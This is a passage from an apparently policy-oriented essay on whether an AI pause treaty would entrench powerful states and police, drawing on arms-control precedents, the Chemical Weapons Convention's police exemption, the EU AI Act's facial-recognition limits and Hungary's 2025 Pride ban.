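That prediction fits limits on military AI better than a capability pause. An inspector enforcing a ban on military AI would have to work out what each model was for, while one enforcing a cap on all large training runs would only have to know how big each run was. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell a civilian truck from an army transport. The obvious objection was that civilians valued motor vehicles too much, and the main economic objection to a pause is that they value AI too much.

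A large data center resembles a battleship in some respects. It takes many months to build and is visible from above. But a battleship's designers couldn't make a rowboat as powerful by improving its software. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall over thirteen years, the life of the Washington limits, by a factor of

3¹³ ≈ 1.6 million

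The trend is unlikely to last that long, especially if research slows. Still, a ranking based on a fixed compute cap would probably not last as long as one based on tonnage. To last as long as the NPT, an AI agreement would also have to restrict research, which the NPT mostly left unrestricted.

Models are also far easier to copy than warheads. A 100-gigabyte model takes about thirteen minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Like the NPT's cutoff of January 1967, the MIRI draft's treatment of existing models favors those who acted before a certain date. But the comparison is weaker because many of those models are open-weight. A country that had never trained a model could run the same one as Washington or Beijing, whereas the NPT did not give warheads to countries that lacked them. The leading countries would still have many more chips, and would keep their best closed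 models to themselves unless spies stole them.

The missile freeze is a better guide here because it capped launchers but let each side put more warheads on them. An agreement that capped training but not inference would likewise let the countries with the most chips run the most copies of their models and improve them with better tools and post-training. This would favor the United States at first, but the history of multiple warheads suggests that it might later favor whichever country could build data centers and power stations fastest.

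AI has two leading states, as nuclear weapons did, and their governments have begun to talk, but Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the two could manage AI between them. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they note that other countries have significant capabilities and that private companies do most of the work. They also think AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialized factories, and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American chip controls. Their claim about choke points seems too strong. DeepSeek shows that a large country with excellent engineers can get around a rival's controls, but its success is little evidence that Chile or Kenya could do so if the United States and China jointly controlled the supply of advanced chips, which only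 a few companies can make.

They openly propose a cartel. Leading states and companies would set standards that make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, such as special hardware or hidden identifying marks, and impose stricter conditions on everyone else. The proposal's precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate exports of nuclear technology and excluded India from much of that trade until 2008. The cartel wouldn't stop anyone from building stronger AI, so leading states might entrench their advantage through rules on AI whether or not they agreed to a pause. A critic therefore can't attribute all such entrenchment to a pause.

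### What weaker states received

States that complied voluntarily have usually received something in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that the nuclear order rests on bargains, and that the states with nuclear weapons must show they are willing to eliminate them if they want nearly 200 others to keep supporting it. NPT members without the bomb received a promise of help with civilian nuclear power, the disarmament promise in Article VI, and some assurance that their neighbors wouldn't build bombs either. That assurance may have been the most valuable of the three, because a country that would have built a bomb only because its neighbor did is better off if neither has one.

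Japan secured limits on Pacific bases in 1922. The Brussels Act promised Africans protection from slavers, but almost none of their rulers had negotiated it. The treaty's terms reflect the fact that the colonial powers didn't need African consent.

An AI agreement would make every country safer if superintelligence is as dangerous as the agreement's proponents fear. That safety is the main thing the MIRI draft offers a country without frontier AI. A government that doubts the danger would see little reason to accept American and Chinese control over its training runs. Plan A's offer of compute to smaller countries is closer to the NPT's help with nuclear power. In Vaynman and Volpe's chapter, countries outside the cartel would have to adopt its standards to receive advanced military AI or security guarantees, which would mostly benefit allies.

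Miotti's ban on possessing large models goes further than Article VI of the NPT because it would bind the leading countries immediately. A country that could never have trained such a model would get a better deal than it does under the NPT. The ban would also require the United States and China to give up their advantage in AI, and no nuclear power has given up its advantage under the NPT.

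## Rules that bind states abroad and exempt police at home

The fifth step of the claim, as applied to a government's advantage over its own people, depends on how long a treaty would let police use existing AI. Some treaties have banned a weapon in war but allowed police to use it. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997.

### Tear gas and hollow-point bullets

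The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits a soldier from firing tear gas at an enemy trench but allows a police officer to fire the same canister at a demonstration. Article I forbids riot-control agents "as a method of warfare", while Article II(9)(d) permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". According to the Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths*, the treaty defines a riot-control agent as a chemical that is not on its lists of restricted substances and whose irritating or disabling effects begin quickly and disappear soon after exposure ends.

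The exemption came from a compromise. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned poison gas in war, but the United States held that the ban did not cover tear gas and used a great deal of it in Vietnam. During negotiations on the Convention, many delegations wanted to ban tear gas in war, while the United States wanted to keep some military uses. Police forces nearly everywhere also used it, so a ban on the chemical itself had no chance. There was also a good reason to treat war differently. Soldiers in a cloud of gas can't tell whether it is tear gas or nerve gas and may retaliate with lethal gas, which demonstrators don't have.

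The Convention doesn't define law enforcement, which became a problem after October 2002, when Chechen militants took more than 800 hostages in a Moscow theater. Russian forces pumped an anesthetic related to fentanyl into the building before storming it, and 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department statement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Such chemicals act on the central nervous system, and a dose that puts one person in a crowded room to sleep can kill another.

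Russia could argue that this was law enforcement. The word "including" suggests that police may use chemicals for more than riot control, and the treaty bars them only from using chemicals on its most restrictive list. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Dando (2020), thought police should use no chemicals other than riot-control agents. Governments couldn't agree, and Williams reported for SciDev.Net that a review conference for the Convention had dropped a section on incapacitating chemicals from its final document.

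The members narrowed the exemption in December 2021, nineteen years after the siege, by 85 votes to 10. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), a decision of the organization that administers the treaty, declares that spraying these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement. According to TASS, Russia's envoy objected that the decision contradicted the Convention and didn't specify which of about 10,000 substances it covered.

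The decision protects people from their own police, but its supporters were also worried about war. The State Department said it had long been concerned that some countries were using the police exemption to hide work on weapons. Foreign governments have no such reason to object to tear gas, which the police still have. A program that breaks into a dissident's phone can also break into a foreign minister's. If an AI treaty exempted the police, other governments might therefore eventually object to police hacking tools, but they would have much less reason to object to surveillance cameras.

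Voting rules also mattered. Russia could not block the decision because the Convention's members can decide by a two-thirds majority when they can't reach consensus. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could block any such change, so a police exemption would be harder to narrow than Russia's was.

The Hague declaration of 1899 on expanding bullets is an older example. It banned bullets that flatten easily in the human body, but only in wars between its signatories, so it did not cover colonial wars or policing. Many police forces still use hollow-point bullets, partly because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

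Both exemptions have lasted as long as the bans they belong to, which is good evidence that a police exemption in an AI treaty could last for decades. But the exemption wouldn't necessarily keep a government in power. Ukraine's president fled in the winter of 2013–14 even though police had fired tear gas at protesters for months.

### European limits on police AI

The EU's AI Act does not cover national security, but it restricts the police. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) has banned them from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, mainly live facial recognition, in which software checks passers-by against a list while the cameras are filming. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing such cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. The Act is more lenient about searching recorded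 footage.

| | Live matching | Matching recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Permitted purposes | Finding missing people and victims of certain crimes; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes | Searches linked to a crime, a threatened crime or a missing person |
| Approval | A court or independent authority in advance; in an emergency, police must ask within 24 hours | A court or other authority within 48 hours; none needed for first identifying a suspect |
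| National law | Must authorize the use | May be stricter |

The ban on live matching makes it harder for police to pick a known activist out of a crowd and arrest them on the spot. But police who film a march can match the faces that evening and send the penalties by post. The search must be linked to a crime, and a government can create that link by making the march illegal.

The ban is also easier to enforce against companies than against police. A company that violates it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, and how much. If a national government won't enforce the Act, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice.

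The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention covers public authorities, including the police, but it excludes national defense, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still be consistent with international human rights law. Ordinary policing is covered unless national security is at stake, and a government will usually be the first to decide whether it is. The parties report to a conference of their own representatives, and the treaty creates no court that could overrule them.

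### Hungary's law against Pride

Hungary tested the EU's rules almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament let the police ban events that violated a 2021 law against showing minors content about homosexuality or gender change. According to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026), this made Hungary the first EU country to outlaw such assemblies. Marchers risked fines of up to €500, and organizers a year in prison.

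The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, found that the law also let the authorities use facial recognition to identify the perpetrators of any petty offense. Taking part in a banned march was one such offense. EDRi notes in *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* that jaywalking was another.

A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the law's legality would depend on whether the police matched faces live or afterward. Rights groups thought the law plainly allowed live matching. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) recounts that nearly 50 of them urged the Commission to act before the Budapest Pride march in June, and that three groups asked it in September to begin formal proceedings. The digital rights group EFF complained that the Commission had yet to respond to calls for interim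 measures. The European Parliament debated the law in April 2025, but it cannot bring such proceedings itself.

An estimated 200,000 people marched in Budapest despite the threat, according to DW (2026), and the organizers put the number at 350,000 to 400,000. The police later said they would not punish participants. Identifying the marchers would have taken little computing, since one H100 chip at a tenth of its top speed could compare 200,000 faces with those of all 9.5 million Hungarians in about 20 seconds. But to punish the marchers, officials would then have had to open 200,000 cases less than a year before an election.

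That election, in April 2026, ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. The same month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law, nearly five years after the Commission began the dispute. Police announced in May that they would not ban the 2026 march, according to Agence Europe's *Budapest Pride 2026 authorised* (2026). The AI Act seems to have contributed little to this result.

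The new government was slower to change the law. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that the interior minister said Pride "must be made possible" but that amending the assembly law was not an immediate priority. Czene (2026) reported in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* that the police still had the legal power to ban the march on the day it took place. A lawyer quoted in that article suspected that they had not banned it because the government had changed. Kárpáti reported in *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* that the rules permitting biometric surveillance were also still in force.

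A surveillance power can outlast the government that wanted it because the next government is busy with other things. On October 13, 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the provisions against depicting or promoting sexual and gender diversity in material for minors. The amendment weakened the legal basis for banning Pride, but would not by itself have ended the power to match faces for petty offenses, which was in a separate law. EUalive's *Hungary’s Magyar dismantles Orbán’s anti-LGBTQ+ law* (2026) describes no change to facial recognition.

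### Controls on surveillance exports

Governments restrict exports of some surveillance technology. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added to the control list systems for monitoring internet traffic and for controlling "intrusion software", which can secretly extract data from a computer or phone. Members agree on the list by consensus, and each decides which exports to license.

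The controls can help people in the buyer's country if the seller's government wants them to. In 2016, Italy revoked the general export license of Hacking Team, an Italian company, after leaked emails revealed that it sold spyware to repressive governments. But the controls don't restrict what the Italian police may use in Italy. China, the largest exporter of surveillance AI in the study by Beraja and colleagues, doesn't take part in the controls, which generally don't cover ordinary face-matching software anyway. A pause could use similar licenses to keep equipment from abusive foreign governments, but the governments issuing the licenses would remain free to watch their own citizens.

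### Banning particular uses

A pause treaty could instead ban particular uses of AI by every government. The AI Act's distinction between live and recorded footage suggests that such a ban should depend on the purpose of the surveillance, because police can often achieve the same purpose with another technique. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet invented, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. An AI treaty could forbid identifying people because they attended a peaceful protest, whatever software the police used.

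A rule about quantities could help inspectors too. Suppose the police in a country of 100 million people write 5 million crime reports a year, each 500 tokens long. That comes to about 7 million tokens a day. An H100 at a tenth of its top speed could run a 100-billion-parameter model on

9.9 × 10¹³ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 500 tokens a second

or about 43 million a day, so one chip would be enough. Reading everyone's messages would take about 6,300. An inspector who found 6,300 chips in a ministry that had declared only crime reports would have good reason for suspicion, without having read any messages. The ministry could get around this by declaring a vaguer purpose or by renting chips from a commercial data center.

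Foreign inspectors might therefore detect mass surveillance, but their governments would gain little by punishing it. Enforcement would mostly fall to each country's own courts and regulators. Even where these are strong, police look for ways around a ban. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and officers later asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. The EU is unusual because its members have given a common court power over their laws and depend on a common budget. In 2022 it froze funds for Hungary over rule-of-law concerns, and it released €4.2 billion on the day of the October vote after separate anti-corruption reforms. A pause treaty could threaten to withhold chips instead, but this would not work against a country that made its own.

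### Limits on access to monitoring data

If inspectors need to monitor data centers, a treaty or national law could forbid governments from using the resulting data for anything else. Germany has a similar rule for its truck toll system, which records where trucks travel. The law forbids anyone to use or seize those records for other purposes. Police who wanted the records for murder investigations called for the rule to be relaxed, but it stayed in place.

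Singapore's government promised that data from a Covid contact-tracing program would be used only for tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. After an outcry, parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime.

People in secret databases are harder to protect because they don't know they have anything to challenge. In 2020 the FBI searched communications gathered for foreign intelligence, looking for information about 133 people arrested in connection with protests. Government auditors found the searches, and a special court reviewed them, but the public learned of them only in 2023.

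These cases suggest that legal limits can work where judges and voters can punish a breach. Elsewhere the best protection is to collect less data, for instance by limiting the connections between chips instead of requiring operators to keep readable records.

### What courts can do

A court can order the police to stop, but it depends on them to obey. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that Hungarian police banned a march planned by four civil society groups, or a version of it, five times between May 26 and June 28, 2025. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, overturned three of the bans, each within about a week, and the police soon issued new ones. After the first ruling, the police formally complied by accepting the event, but only a few hours before it was due to begin, and the organizers postponed it. The police also banned a World Animal Day event in Pécs because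 its organizer had close ties to the organizers of Pride.

The Kúria also upheld some of the bans, so the dispute was partly about a bad law and not only disobedience. Lower courts protected individuals better. In March 2026 two of them suspended the criminal cases against Budapest's mayor and the organizer of Pécs Pride and referred the law to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the mayor in June in light of the EU ruling, according to XpatLoop's *NGOs Call for Repeal of Laws that Prevent Pride Parades in Hungary* (2026).

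In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for. The force adopted clearer rules and later resumed using the technology.

International courts have less power over a government that is willing to leave them. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police had tracked down with facial recognition after he rode the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia the year before, and Russia no longer complied with the court's judgments. A pause treaty that relied on an international court could have the same problem, especially in the countries whose citizens most needed the court's rulings.

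### Publication and expiry dates

Foreign governments may care more about making police disclose their AI than about limiting how police use it, because a police data center could hide forbidden training. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to declare the riot-control agents they hold, but not other police chemicals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has proposed that states declare the types and quantities of all toxic chemicals they keep for law enforcement, so that nobody can use the police exemption to disguise a weapons program.

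An equivalent rule for AI would help citizens only if the declarations were public. States might prefer to share them with inspectors alone, and the AI Act sets a poor example by putting police systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see. Much of the research on Chinese police AI described earlier relied on published government procurement contracts, which showed what the police were buying and when. But publication didn't stop the purchases, because Chinese newspapers and courts couldn't act on what the contracts showed.

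Expiry dates have forced the US Congress to debate surveillance powers again, with mixed results. Congress enacted Section 702, which allows the surveillance program that the FBI searched, in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, adding some restrictions. It also renewed another surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, several times. But Section 215's expiry in 2015 helped opponents end the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress let the expanded power lapse in 2020.

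If a power lasts for a fixed term and has the same chance of renewal each time, its average life is

length of term ÷ (1 − chance of renewal)

A power that expires every five years unless renewed would last 50 years on average if each renewal had a 90 percent chance of passing, and ten years if the chance were 50 percent. An expiry date is therefore a weak limit where a ruler controls the legislature and a much stronger one where the government sometimes changes hands. If Hungary's facial recognition power had come with a two-year limit, it would have ended by the spring of 2027 without a repeal unless the new government renewed it.
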